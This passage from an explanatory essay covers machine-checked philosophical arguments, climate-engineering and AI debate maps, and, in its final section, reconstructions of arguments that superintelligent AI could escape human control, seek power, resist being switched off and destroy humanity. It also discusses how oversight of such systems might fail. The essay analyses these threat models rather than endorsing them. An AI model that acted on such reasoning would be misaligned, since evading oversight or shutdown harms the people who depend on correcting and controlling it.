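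In another experiment, they replaced Gödel's axioms about positive properties with the same axioms about negative ones, and derived the necessary existence of an "Evil-like" being with exactly the same properties as the God-like being. Nothing in the axioms connects "positive" with goodness, so readers who find them plausible because they take "positive" to mean "good" are adding that connection themselves.

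### When everything true is necessary

Scott's version implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, so nothing could have gone differently. Logicians call this modal collapse, and most people find it hard to accept. Suppose it is raining. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so being God-like necessarily implies this property. Since there is necessarily a God-like being, it is necessarily raining. The same reasoning applies to every truth.

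Philosophers knew about modal collapse long before provers confirmed it. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed it. Others have tried to remove it by changing the axioms, which led to the clearest case of a dispute settled by computer.

The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson proposed new axioms that avoid modal collapse. Two of them state that positive properties are necessarily positive and that necessary existence is positive. The logician Petr Hájek claimed that these two follow from the others. Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that this holds only if the same individuals exist in every possible world, an assumption Anderson had not intended. Hájek apparently accepted the correction.

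Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo tested both readings in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*. Hájek was right that the two axioms are redundant, whether or not the same individuals exist in every world. The provers also reached the conclusion without either axiom in one of Hájek's later versions, where he had kept both.

In a footnote, however, Anderson had suggested a mixed reading, in which some premises are about everything that could exist and others only about what does exist. On that reading, the axiom about necessary existence is not redundant, and Nitpick finds a countermodel to the conclusion. The provers could settle the dispute because it was about which conclusions follow from which premises.

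*A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) presents a version of the argument, found through experiments with a proof assistant, that drops essence and necessary existence and avoids modal collapse. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) returns to modal collapse. Provers can produce versions of an argument much faster than people can decide whether any are worth believing. Benzmüller, in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, says that theologians and philosophers now need to examine the new variants.

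### A paradox in a theory of abstract objects

Zalta is also known for a theory of abstract objects, which distinguishes two ways of having a property. A living detective exemplifies the property of being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, an abstract object, only encodes it. This means that the property is part of how we conceive of him. According to the theory, for any collection of properties there is an abstract object that encodes exactly those properties.

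Without restrictions, this leads to a paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let x be the abstract object that encodes only K. If x exemplifies K, then x encodes a property that it does not exemplify. Since x encodes only K, that property is K, so x does not exemplify K. If x does not exemplify K, then x encodes a property that it does not exemplify, so x exemplifies K.

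Zalta knew of this paradox and had blocked it by banning properties like K, which depend on what a thing encodes. While translating the theory into Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner discovered that the paradox could return if the banned condition was placed inside a description of the form "the thing such that...", which the rules did not cover. Zalta revised the theory, and Kirchner and colleagues describe how the Isabelle version became a way to test further changes.

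This is a stronger result than the one about Gödel. The paradox was old, but the theory's author had believed it was excluded, and the discovery changed a theory he was still developing. Branden Fitelson and Zalta had earlier used Prover9 to find a smaller error of this kind, in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a previous paper, co-written by Zalta, had left to readers as an exercise.

### Interpreting Lowe's argument

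Gödel wrote his argument in symbols, but most philosophical arguments are in prose, so an analyst has to decide what the words mean. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their method for deciding this computational hermeneutics, after the study of interpretation. They start by assuming that the author's argument is valid and look for a reading that makes it so. They translate the sentences, run the provers, change a premise, a definition or the logic itself, and repeat. They stop when further changes bring no real improvement and the result still resembles what the author wrote.

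Their example is an argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who defines God as a necessary concrete being. "Necessary" means existing in every possible world, and "concrete" means existing in time. Lowe's premises include the following:

- Some necessary abstract beings exist. (Lowe has numbers in mind.)
- All abstract beings depend on something else for their existence.
- All dependent beings depend on independent beings.
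- No contingent being, one that exists in only some worlds, can explain the existence of a necessary being.

Three more premises are that dependent beings need an explanation, cannot explain themselves, and can be explained only by what they depend on. Lowe concludes that numbers depend on a necessary concrete being.

| Round | Main change | Result for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct translation | Countermodel |
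| 2 | Three hidden premises added | Proof |
| 3 | "Explains" treated as the reverse of "depends on" | Proof, with axiom T |
| 4 | Lowe's definition of dependence added, explanation dropped | Proof |
| 5 | "Necessary" treated as an ordinary property, with no possible worlds | Proof |
| 6 | "Necessary abstract being" changed to "necessarily abstract being" | Proof, with axiom T |
| 7 | New account of "necessary being", with two of the premises from round 2 | Proof |

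Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used countermodels to revise Lowe's argument. In round 1, Nitpick found one in which something was abstract in one world and concrete in another. They added the premise that whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract, since numbers, for example, presumably can't become concrete. The next countermodel contained concrete beings that did not exist, so they added the premise that whatever is concrete exists. Sledgehammer then found a proof, which also needed axiom B. They count axiom B and the two added premises as hidden premises of Lowe's argument.

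Each premise looks harmless, but together they imply that every concrete thing exists necessarily. If a chair, for example, were abstract in some other possible world, it would be necessarily abstract there, and by axiom B it would then be abstract here too. Since the chair is concrete here, it is concrete in every possible world, and because concrete things exist, it exists in all of them. That makes the chair a necessary concrete being, which is Lowe's definition of God. Lowe says explicitly that there can be contingent concrete beings, so he could not have accepted all three premises.

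After each change, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tested for trivial results by checking that the premises did not make every being or every truth necessary. The premises passed because abstract beings could still fail to exist. A prover could easily show that the premises make every concrete being necessary, but someone has to think to test for it. The proof in round 2 also never uses Lowe's premises about explanation, which suggests that the conclusion came mostly from the added premises.

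Rounds 3 and 4 avoid this problem but have other drawbacks. Round 3 assumes that one thing explains another exactly when the second depends on the first, which Lowe denies. Round 4 uses Lowe's own suggestion that if x depends on y, then necessarily x exists only if y does. So if a number exists necessarily and depends on a concrete being, that being must exist necessarily too. This version is simple and close to Lowe's words, but it makes half of his premises unnecessary, and he had said that the argument didn't rely on this definition. The proof in Round 5 works without possible worlds, which casts doubt on his claim that the argument is about possibility and necessity.

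Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that by round 6 they are improving the argument more than interpreting it. They think that round 3 may be closest to Lowe's text, but prefer round 7 as the best balance between interpretation and criticism. They don't claim that round 7 is the right one, and invite readers to continue. Because the method starts by assuming that the argument is valid, a successful proof is weak evidence that the author had a good argument. The proofs are more useful for showing what Lowe would have to accept, in each version, to reach his conclusion.

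An argument's place in a debate can narrow the choice between versions of it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, propose looking for readings that make each argument valid while keeping those under which the arguments still attack or support one another as their authors intended. This combines theorem proving with the frameworks of the previous section, and they have since applied it to arguments about climate engineering.

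### Gewirth's moral argument

The same two researchers also encoded an ethical argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. He held that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. On his account, agents regard their purposes as good and need freedom and well-being to achieve any of them, so they must hold that others ought not to interfere with their freedom or well-being. Their only ground for claiming this right is that they are agents, so they must grant it to all other agents.

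The encoding of Gewirth's argument combines a logic of obligation with a logic for words like "I", because the argument starts from an agent's own point of view and ends with a rule for everybody. Isabelle verified that the conclusion follows from premises about how goodness, need and obligation are connected. Gewirth's critics have mainly attacked the step from what an agent needs to what others owe that agent. In the formal version, they can reject the premises that allow this step and accept the rest of the proof.

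## What happened when policy debates were mapped or formalized?

Unlike the arguments for God's existence, which each had one main author and a handful of premises, policy debates have many authors, who mix forecasts with value judgments and answer one another over years. The closest precedent for formalizing disputes about AI strategy is the debate over climate engineering, which is large-scale technical intervention in the climate to offset global warming. Proposals include injecting sulphur particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and fertilizing the ocean so that algae take up carbon dioxide.

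As in the AI debate, supporters want to develop a risky technology in case the world needs it, and opponents fear that research will lead to use even if it isn't needed. Some people want an international moratorium, but others reply that it would only make researchers work in secret.

### A map for the German government

Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research commissioned a study of the ethics of climate engineering. The English version, *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012), contains a map of 106 numbered arguments with a commentary. Betz and Cacean thought that advisers should not tell a democratic government which values to hold, so their advice consists of if-then statements. For example, if someone holds certain values and accepts a certain forecast, then they should dismiss a particular objection and adopt a particular policy.

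Betz and Cacean collected the literature, drew the map, and revised it after presenting it at two meetings in 2010. They summarized most arguments in a sentence or two and wrote out only some as premises and conclusions. The debate covered more than a dozen technologies, so the arguments refer to an unnamed "technology T". A reader has to substitute a particular technology, such as ocean fertilization, before judging whether the premises are true.

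At the center of the map is an argument for starting research immediately:

- The technology should be ready for use at some point in the future.
- Immediate research will probably make it ready in time.
- There is no better way to achieve this.
- The side effects of the research are negligible compared with the benefit of having the technology ready.
- If all of this is true, research ought to start immediately.
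- Therefore, research ought to start immediately.

Hardly anyone in the debate had stated this argument, and Betz and Cacean had no source to cite for it. They inferred it from the objections and supporting points people made about its premises. The map also showed that people had argued at length about the first and fourth premises but had said very little about whether there was a better way, even though other arguments for research need a similar premise.

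Supporters and opponents also turned out to rely on the same principle. The best-known argument for having the technology ready is that using it might one day be the lesser evil. Written out, this argument needs a version of the precautionary principle, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the worst outcomes are catastrophic. One of the arguments against ever using the technology contains this premise word for word. The two sides reach different conclusions because supporters think the worst outcome could be worse without the technology, while opponents think it would be worse with it.

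Writing out the lesser-evil argument also showed that it isn't refuted by the natural objection that climate engineering might make things worse. Supporters claim only that a situation may arise in which using climate engineering is the lesser evil, and the two claims can both be true. To contradict the supporters, critics have to say that nobody will ever be able to rule out that the technology would make the worst outcome worse. So the two sides disagree about what research could establish. Some critics argue, for example, that only a test as large as full deployment could show whether the technology works.

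### What each position commits people to

Betz and Cacean think the map's most important use in policy advice may be to check whether a position is coherent. To be coherent, people have to accept whatever follows from the claims they accept and reject every direct objection to those claims. The table gives three of the four example positions that Betz and Cacean worked through.

| Position | Must also accept | Must also reject | Can leave open |
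|---|---|---|---|
| Develop cloud brightening, because it is cheaper and easier than cutting emissions | That it is comparatively easy to use | That cutting emissions takes priority; that using cloud brightening is morally wrong | The lesser-evil argument |
| Study ocean fertilization only to learn its risks, because using it would be wrong | That cutting emissions takes priority | That it should be ready for use; the lesser-evil argument for it | Most of the reasons why using it would be wrong |
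| Do not develop stratospheric particles, because this shifts risks to future generations and lacks the world's informed consent | Nothing further | At least one premise of the central argument; that the particles are a cheaper and easier substitute for cutting emissions | Most objections to the central argument |

This is a weak test that many incompatible positions pass, because people can coherently reject an argument by naming a premise they don't accept, without giving a reason. Still, a minister who likes cloud brightening because it is cheap can see early on that this position means giving up the priority of cutting emissions, a priority that most participants in the debate conceded.

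Some of the commitments depend on links that Betz and Cacean judged by eye. They say that people in the first row must also reject the argument that research is worthwhile because it will encourage emission cuts, since that argument assumes that cutting emissions takes priority. But as they write it out, its premise is only that governments should encourage emission cuts. Someone could accept that and still think that cloud brightening is more efficient.

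The study became part of an assessment for the ministry that also covered science and law. It is unclear whether the map changed any of the ministry's decisions. Betz and Cacean had published a version of the map dated February 24, 2011, in *The moral controversy about Climate Engineering* (2011), and they dated a newer one February 13, 2012. In the book, published in 2012, they called their analysis preliminary and said it needed continuous updates. They had counted 44 new articles on geoengineering in 2011 alone. Eight years later, researchers who reused the map expected it to be partly out of date already.

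### From prose to proof

In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) encoded eight of the 106 arguments in Isabelle, using the interpretive method they had tried on Lowe's argument. All eight concern the risks of using climate engineering. One is the termination problem, which is that climate engineering has no viable exit option and that stopping deployment abruptly leads to catastrophic climate change.

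This is a warning without a stated conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller took the conclusion to be that a catastrophe is possible, and added the premise that deployment may in fact stop abruptly. With S for "deployment stops abruptly", K for "there is a catastrophe" and ◇ for "possibly", the argument becomes:

- ◇S (added)
- S → K
- Therefore, ◇K (added)

Under the if-then claim, every possible world in which deployment stops abruptly also contains a catastrophe. So if an abrupt stop is possible, a catastrophe is possible too. Nitpick confirmed that these statements are consistent, and a prover verified the argument. The formal version omits the remark about exit options.

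The map has an arrow from the termination problem to the claim that using climate engineering is morally wrong. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treated this arrow as an argument in its own right, which had to be valid. Nitpick showed that it wasn't by finding a countermodel in which a catastrophe is possible but using the technology is not wrong. After they added the premise that using the technology is wrong if it could be catastrophic, the prover could derive the conclusion. The further step from "wrong" to "not desirable" needed one more premise.

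The one premise that supporters would dispute is that a possible catastrophe makes deployment wrong, and the original map shows this premise only as an arrow. People who accept the lesser-evil argument agree that climate engineering could be catastrophic, but they think using it may still be right if the alternative could be even worse.

Another of the eight arguments needed a premise about the word "possible". Its stated premise is that institutions may be unable to control a risky technology over long periods. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise that a catastrophe is possible if institutions can't control the technology, and concluded that a catastrophe is possible. Nitpick again found a countermodel, because it follows from these premises only that a catastrophe is possibly possible. The argument becomes valid with the further premise that whatever is possibly possible is possible.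 Many systems of modal logic include this principle, but people in a policy debate would be unlikely to state it.

### Checking an attack

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also defined what the arrows mean. Argument A attacks argument B if A's conclusion is inconsistent with B's premises. A supports B if A's conclusion implies one of B's premises. Software can test both conditions.

Consider the argument that using climate engineering is wrong because nobody can reliably predict its side effects. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller gave it two premises:

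- Climate engineering has unpredictable side effects.
- Any intervention with unpredictable side effects is wrong. (added)

An objector replies that people never completely foresee the consequences of their actions. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to show that this reply is consistent with both premises. It could be that every intervention has unpredictable side effects and is wrong. To get a contradiction, they had to add the premise that cutting emissions is not wrong. The objection then works, because cutting emissions also has unpredictable side effects and so would be wrong by the second premise.

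Under these definitions, the objection also supports the argument it is meant to refute. If all interventions have unpredictable side effects, then so does climate engineering, which is the argument's first premise. Someone who makes this objection accepts this factual premise and disputes only the moral rule.

Betz and Cacean had already written out this argument with a narrower rule, that it is wrong to use a "risk technology" as long as nobody can reliably predict its side effects. The objection that all actions have unforeseen consequences contradicts none of their premises, and they concluded that it may not apply to the argument. So the objection seems to fail against one careful reconstruction but can succeed against another, whose rule also covers cutting emissions. Its success there requires an extra premise that most people would grant.

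The formalization also led Fuenmayor and Benzmüller to redraw part of the map. Originally, the claim that irreversible interventions unacceptably narrow the options of future generations supported the claim that climate engineering is irreversible. They changed the map so that the two claims jointly support the main conclusion. They also moved an objection, that cutting emissions is partly irreversible too, from the claim about climate engineering to the claim about future generations. This makes sense because the objection doesn't deny that climate engineering is irreversible.

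The original drawing is defensible, however. Betz and Cacean say the first argument also assumes a ban on irreversible interventions, and the second box is a reason for that ban. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reduced the first argument to its one stated sentence, which left the second box with nothing to support. Where an arrow should go depends on how much an analyst thinks each author left unsaid.

People did most of the work in this exercise. Betz and Cacean had found the arguments in the literature, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated them by hand. Countermodels showed that premises were missing, and Sledgehammer found the smallest sets of premises sufficient for a proof, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to think of the missing ones themselves. They meant the result as a demonstration of the method and put the files online for others to improve.

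Engineers have also debated whether it is worth formalizing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as an aircraft is safe enough to use. Researchers have begun to write them for AI systems. The computer scientist John Rushby has argued for checking the logic of safety cases by machine, so that reviewers can concentrate on whether the premises are true. In 2015 Patrick Graydon found little evidence that formalizing these arguments brings the benefits its supporters expect.

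### "Can computers think?"

A much larger map covers a debate about AI itself. *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (Yoshimi 2004) describes how a team led by Robert Horn read more than 400 articles and books on whether machines can think. Between 1992 and 1997, the team extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors and sorted them into 77 smaller debates, such as whether computers can be creative. The map filled seven paper posters. According to DebateGraph's web page *Can computers think?*, each poster is three feet by four.

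Horn (1998), in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, explains why the debate over whether machines can think needed a map. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. If Turing came back and asked how the argument had gone, Horn says, nobody could give him a serious answer without reading some 300 journals and books. Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, agreed that a map was needed, because the relevant articles were scattered across disciplines and few people were competent in all of them.

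Horn's intended readers were students and scholars, and no decision depended on the maps. One graduate student told the team that the maps would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year. Others were frustrated that the maps gave no verdict, and Horn replied that readers should reach their own.

Horn's team had rules for inclusion that would leave out much of the present dispute over AI strategy. The team accepted only arguments from established publications and excluded newsgroups, online forums and e-mail, where they thought positions were still developing. They also left out tentative arguments, because it was too hard to tell exactly what the author was claiming. Today much of the argument about pausing AI takes place on blogs, and careful writers hedge their forecasts. The rules would exclude Irving's exchange with Alexander, for example. But without them, mappers would need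 another way to keep the map a manageable size.

Horn's links were more loosely defined than those in the climate map. A "disputed by" arrow could stand for a contradiction, a counterexample or a complaint about emphasis. Yoshimi later proposed stricter conditions: the disputing argument's conclusion has to contradict some statement in its target, the argument has to be relevant, and its author has to intend it as a challenge. Relevance can be tested by turning the target into a question and checking whether the objection tries to answer it. For example, the claim that computers can think if they pass the Turing test, which requires them to pass for human in conversation, becomes the question of whether computers that pass the test can think. "Computers can't think, because they can't be creative" doesn't answer that question, so it belongs elsewhere on the map, even if its author meant it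 as a reply.

The team also had to compress the chains of replies to fit everything onto seven posters, and Yoshimi says that this largely lost the debate's formal structure. The posters could not include later arguments, although Horn had complained that there was no way to get an up-to-date briefing on the debate. Others have tried to transfer the maps to software, and Open University's *Work on Robert Horn's "Great Debate" Map* describes one such effort, with a tool called ClaiMapper.

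### Maps for people who have to decide

Some mapping methods are meant for groups that are still deciding. In an issue-based information system, which the design theorist Horst Rittel pioneered around 1970, people start with a question, list possible answers, and attach arguments for and against each. Jeff Conklin's dialogue mapping uses the same structure for live discussions.

Yoshimi distinguishes this kind of deliberation from debate. People who deliberate usually want to reach agreement within weeks or months, and they consider all the arguments without being strongly committed to any. A debate map records a longer controversy between committed opponents. A group can discard its deliberation map once it has decided, but someone has to keep adding new arguments to a map of a continuing controversy. Disputes over AI strategy involve both deliberation and debate. A company may have to decide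 this month whether to release a model, while the argument over superintelligence has lasted for years.

### The cost of a large map

The Society Library, a nonprofit, has mapped the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Its head, writing as justjamiejoyce, reports in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that the map has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. It took roughly 8,000 hours of research, which is about four years of full-time work for one person, or over 80 minutes per entry. The map is too large to fit on a screen, and it is unfinished because the grant ran out.

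The post is a reply to Scott Alexander, who had argued that projects to fix debate with software are doomed, partly because few people who argue online want a more rigorous way to do it. The Society Library's head agrees that few do, but says the maps are for everyone else, such as a city council member who has to vote tomorrow and has not read the research. Alexander also objected that small maps oversimplify and large ones are unwieldy. The reply is that large maps are complicated because the debates are, and that nobody can keep thousands of connected claims in mind without writing them down.

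The post lists people who have asked for help, including a mediator working with cities on ballot decisions, a senator, a think tank and OpenAI's policy team. These requests are evidence of demand among decision-makers. But the post does not name any decision that a map changed, and its author has an interest in defending the work.

Many of these users don't want a map, so the Society Library turns its research into reports, decision models or chatbots, and keeps the map as a record for anyone who wants to check the work. A busy official may therefore never see the premises in the map.

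Drafting now takes much less work because of AI, and the Society Library builds maps ten times the size of the one for Diablo Canyon. But checking a map that large would take one person almost 1,000 hours at just one minute per entry, and a minute is hardly enough to read a source, let alone notice a missing premise.

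## What has writing out the premises shown about the case for AI risk?

Philosophers have written out several versions of the argument that AI could destroy humanity, and a few arguments against worrying about it. They used numbered premises in English, as Betz and Cacean did for climate engineering, and checked the steps by hand.

### One word in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give this version of what they call the standard argument:

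1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would have no control over it. (the singularity claim)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (the orthogonality thesis)
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. If the thesis is true, an extremely intelligent machine might care about nothing except making paperclips, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would be too wise to harm us.

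Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, they take it to mean the general intelligence that humans have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without evaluating the goal. If they are right, the premises are about different kinds of intelligence and the argument is invalid.

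They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes implausible. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A superintelligence should be at least as good at this kind of reflection.

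If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim becomes the problem. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it would win more often if it ran the world. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI able to widen its view that far could also ask whether winning at Go is worth it. They find it arbitrary that advocates of the standard argument assume the machine could conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but apparently not that some things matter more than Go.

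They also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so an AI could not discover a better goal by reflecting. They object that advocates would then have to say that extinction is bad only "in my ethics". The other is that an AI might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible, but say that the assumption needs its own defense and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

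### Can one sense serve both premises?

The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI whose goal is to get paperclips can pursue it through engineering, planning and persuasion, and if it is far better at all of these than any human, people will struggle to stop it. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

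He thinks the complaint about the arbitrary line confuses being able to consider a thought with coming to believe it. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing everyone is bad. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine uses "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", it will correctly conclude, by that standard, that killing everyone isn't bad in itself.

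Häggström gives a similar reason why reflection would rarely change an AI's final goal. Suppose the paperclip maker considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and by that standard keeping the old goal is nearly always better. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker changes its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip maker refuses. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

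This reply assumes that the AI judges everything by one fixed goal, which is close to the point in dispute, and Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular. He says the reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and he doubts it but doesn't rule it out. Even if it holds, humanity might not be safe, because the objective moral truth might be that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, and human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

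Müller answered other critics in the LessWrong thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One critic, who believes in objective moral truths, argued that the orthogonality thesis is about combinations of intelligence and goals, not of intelligence and moral beliefs, so an AI could know that its paperclip project is wrong and carry on. Another imagined a machine that destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then reflects and finds that Go doesn't matter. A third pointed out that humans are generally intelligent and have still devoted their lives to goals as different as genocide, Fermat's Last Theorem and nirvana.

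The critic who imagined the Go machine also pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller agreed that the argument may not need the stronger claim. He also offered a new version:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goal, then AI poses an existential risk.
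2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. Therefore, AI poses an existential risk.

This version is valid, so the original charge no longer applies. Müller now doubts the second premise, because he doubts that a system intelligent enough to escape our control could still have just any goal.

For there to be a risk, a superintelligence only has to be able to have one harmful goal and keep it long enough to act on it, so the argument doesn't need the premise that superintelligence is compatible with every goal. "Intelligence" can then mean skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that Müller and Cannon quote, in both premises. A critic of this version has to claim that any AI able to overpower humanity would give up its harmful goals before acting on them. Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. That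 makes it possible that a machine would too, but it falls far short of showing that any AI this powerful would be certain to.

So both premises can use the word in the same sense, but they then support only a modest conclusion. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of moving from the easily defended claim that a superintelligence *could* be unfriendly to the claim that there is a substantial chance it will be. Bostrom's thesis supports only the first claim. Häggström says that any probability above zero counts as a risk, which is true but of little use to a government deciding what to do. His own estimate, roughly 10% over the next hundred years, rests on reasons he gives in a book, not on the two premises.

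### From "could" to "probably"

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* has likelihoods in the premises. It assumes that people will build superhuman AI, which is at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some, and that nobody will make a special effort to prevent a disaster. The argument is then roughly:

1. At least some superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed.
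2. The outcomes that goal-directed superhuman systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
3. If most superhuman systems have bad goals, a bad future is very likely.
4. Therefore, superhuman AI will probably lead to a future as bad as extinction, by default.

AI Impacts supports the premise about preferred outcomes by arguing that goals that are both useful and safe seem hard to find, while goals that are useful but dangerous are easy to find. For example, a company might profit for a while from an AI whose only goal is to increase its revenue. Many different goals would also give an AI reasons to seek power, an idea that researchers have tried to state and prove as theorems.

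The words "by default" limit the argument to what happens if developers don't try to make AI safe, so someone who thinks they can succeed with enough work can accept all of it.

The first two premises can be true without most systems having bad goals, which the premise about the future requires. For example, if one superhuman system in a hundred is goal-directed and all of those have terrible goals, the first two premises hold but the premise about the future doesn't apply. An advocate could add that most systems will be goal-directed, or that a few bad ones are enough. AI Impacts' supporting reasons point toward the second option, because they include the possibility of a single system quickly destroying humanity, which is a much more specific claim than any of the numbered premises.

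Another problem is that the steps are only likely. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%, so the argument doesn't show that its conclusion is probable. AI Impacts also draws the weaker conclusion that the probability of disaster is not negligible, which a 34% chance would still support.

AI Impacts says that whether the argument works is a quantitative question rather than an analytic one. The answer depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals are from ours, how much smarter it is than us, and how easily it can cause destruction. Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. A horse has goals but doesn't pursue them single-mindedly, which probably makes it more useful. Extra intelligence helps only where there is room to do better. It can't help anyone beat a competent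 player at tic-tac-toe, for example.

AI Impacts also notes that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which are more capable than individuals and pursue goals that can conflict with everyone else's, yet have not wiped us out. An advocate of the argument has to explain why AI is different. Perhaps corporations are harmless in this respect because they are made of people, or perhaps AI's advantage in ability will be far larger than theirs. Both answers are reasonable, but each adds a premise that someone could challenge.

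### Four ways to survive

The simplest reconstruction comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity.

They use "extremely powerful" to mean able to threaten humanity's survival over a few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count a future in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom as destruction.

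The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Cappelen and colleagues ask what could make each premise false and arrive at four "survival stories".

| Story | Premise it denies | What it requires | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI will become extremely powerful | Scientific barriers that hold for thousands of years | Millions of merely human-level AIs might be dangerous enough |
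| Cultural plateau | AI will become extremely powerful | Leaders who think the danger outweighs the benefits and can agree on a lasting ban | Each developer gains by continuing, while everyone shares the risk |
| Alignment | Powerful AI will destroy humanity | AI systems whose goals give them no reason to destroy us, even if they are not moral | People and AI systems may compete for resources and control |
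| Oversight | Powerful AI will destroy humanity | Reliable ways to detect and disable any system that aims to destroy us | Small risks accumulate over thousands of years |

Even if oversight had only a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure over a thousand years would be about 63%.

Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof onto skeptics, who often dismiss stories of destruction as speculative. A forecast that a ban on AI will last for millennia is also speculative. This argument is more effective against people who are confident that humanity will survive than against someone who doesn't know whether it will.

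The stories also lead to different policies, some of which conflict. Cappelen and colleagues think that a ban would most plausibly follow an accident, so preventing accidents might make a ban less likely. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They want safety advocates to be ready to use an accident to argue for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Someone who relies on alignment has reason to treat AI systems well and perhaps give them rights, so that the systems have less cause for conflict with us.

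If the argument's conclusion is false, at least one of its two premises must be false, but the reason could be missing from the list of four stories. The philosopher Leonard Dung (not the Dung who invented argumentation frameworks) objected that friendly superhuman AIs might restrain hostile ones. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story. They also agree with him that their calculation gives only an upper bound on the risk.

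The calculation multiplies the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four has a 50% chance of success, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. This is above the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues regard as a significant danger. A fifth story with the same chance of success would halve the risk to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that omitted stories matter this much, especially if "oversight" already includes AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

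Small disagreements about each story become large ones about the total. An optimist who gives each of the four stories a 90% chance gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist's overall chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that figure is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

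### Did Yudkowsky and Soares leave out their premises?

The best-known recent case for AI doom is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book doesn't set out its premises clearly. They point out that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is a story, and that one of the book's three parts tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

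The premises are not hard to recover, however. Kraus goes through the book's steps in order in his review, and they amount to roughly this:

1. With today's methods, developers can't choose the goals that a superintelligence will end up with.
2. If developers don't choose a superintelligence's goals, those goals will almost certainly leave no place for humans.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone, and nobody could stop it.
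4. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will almost certainly die.

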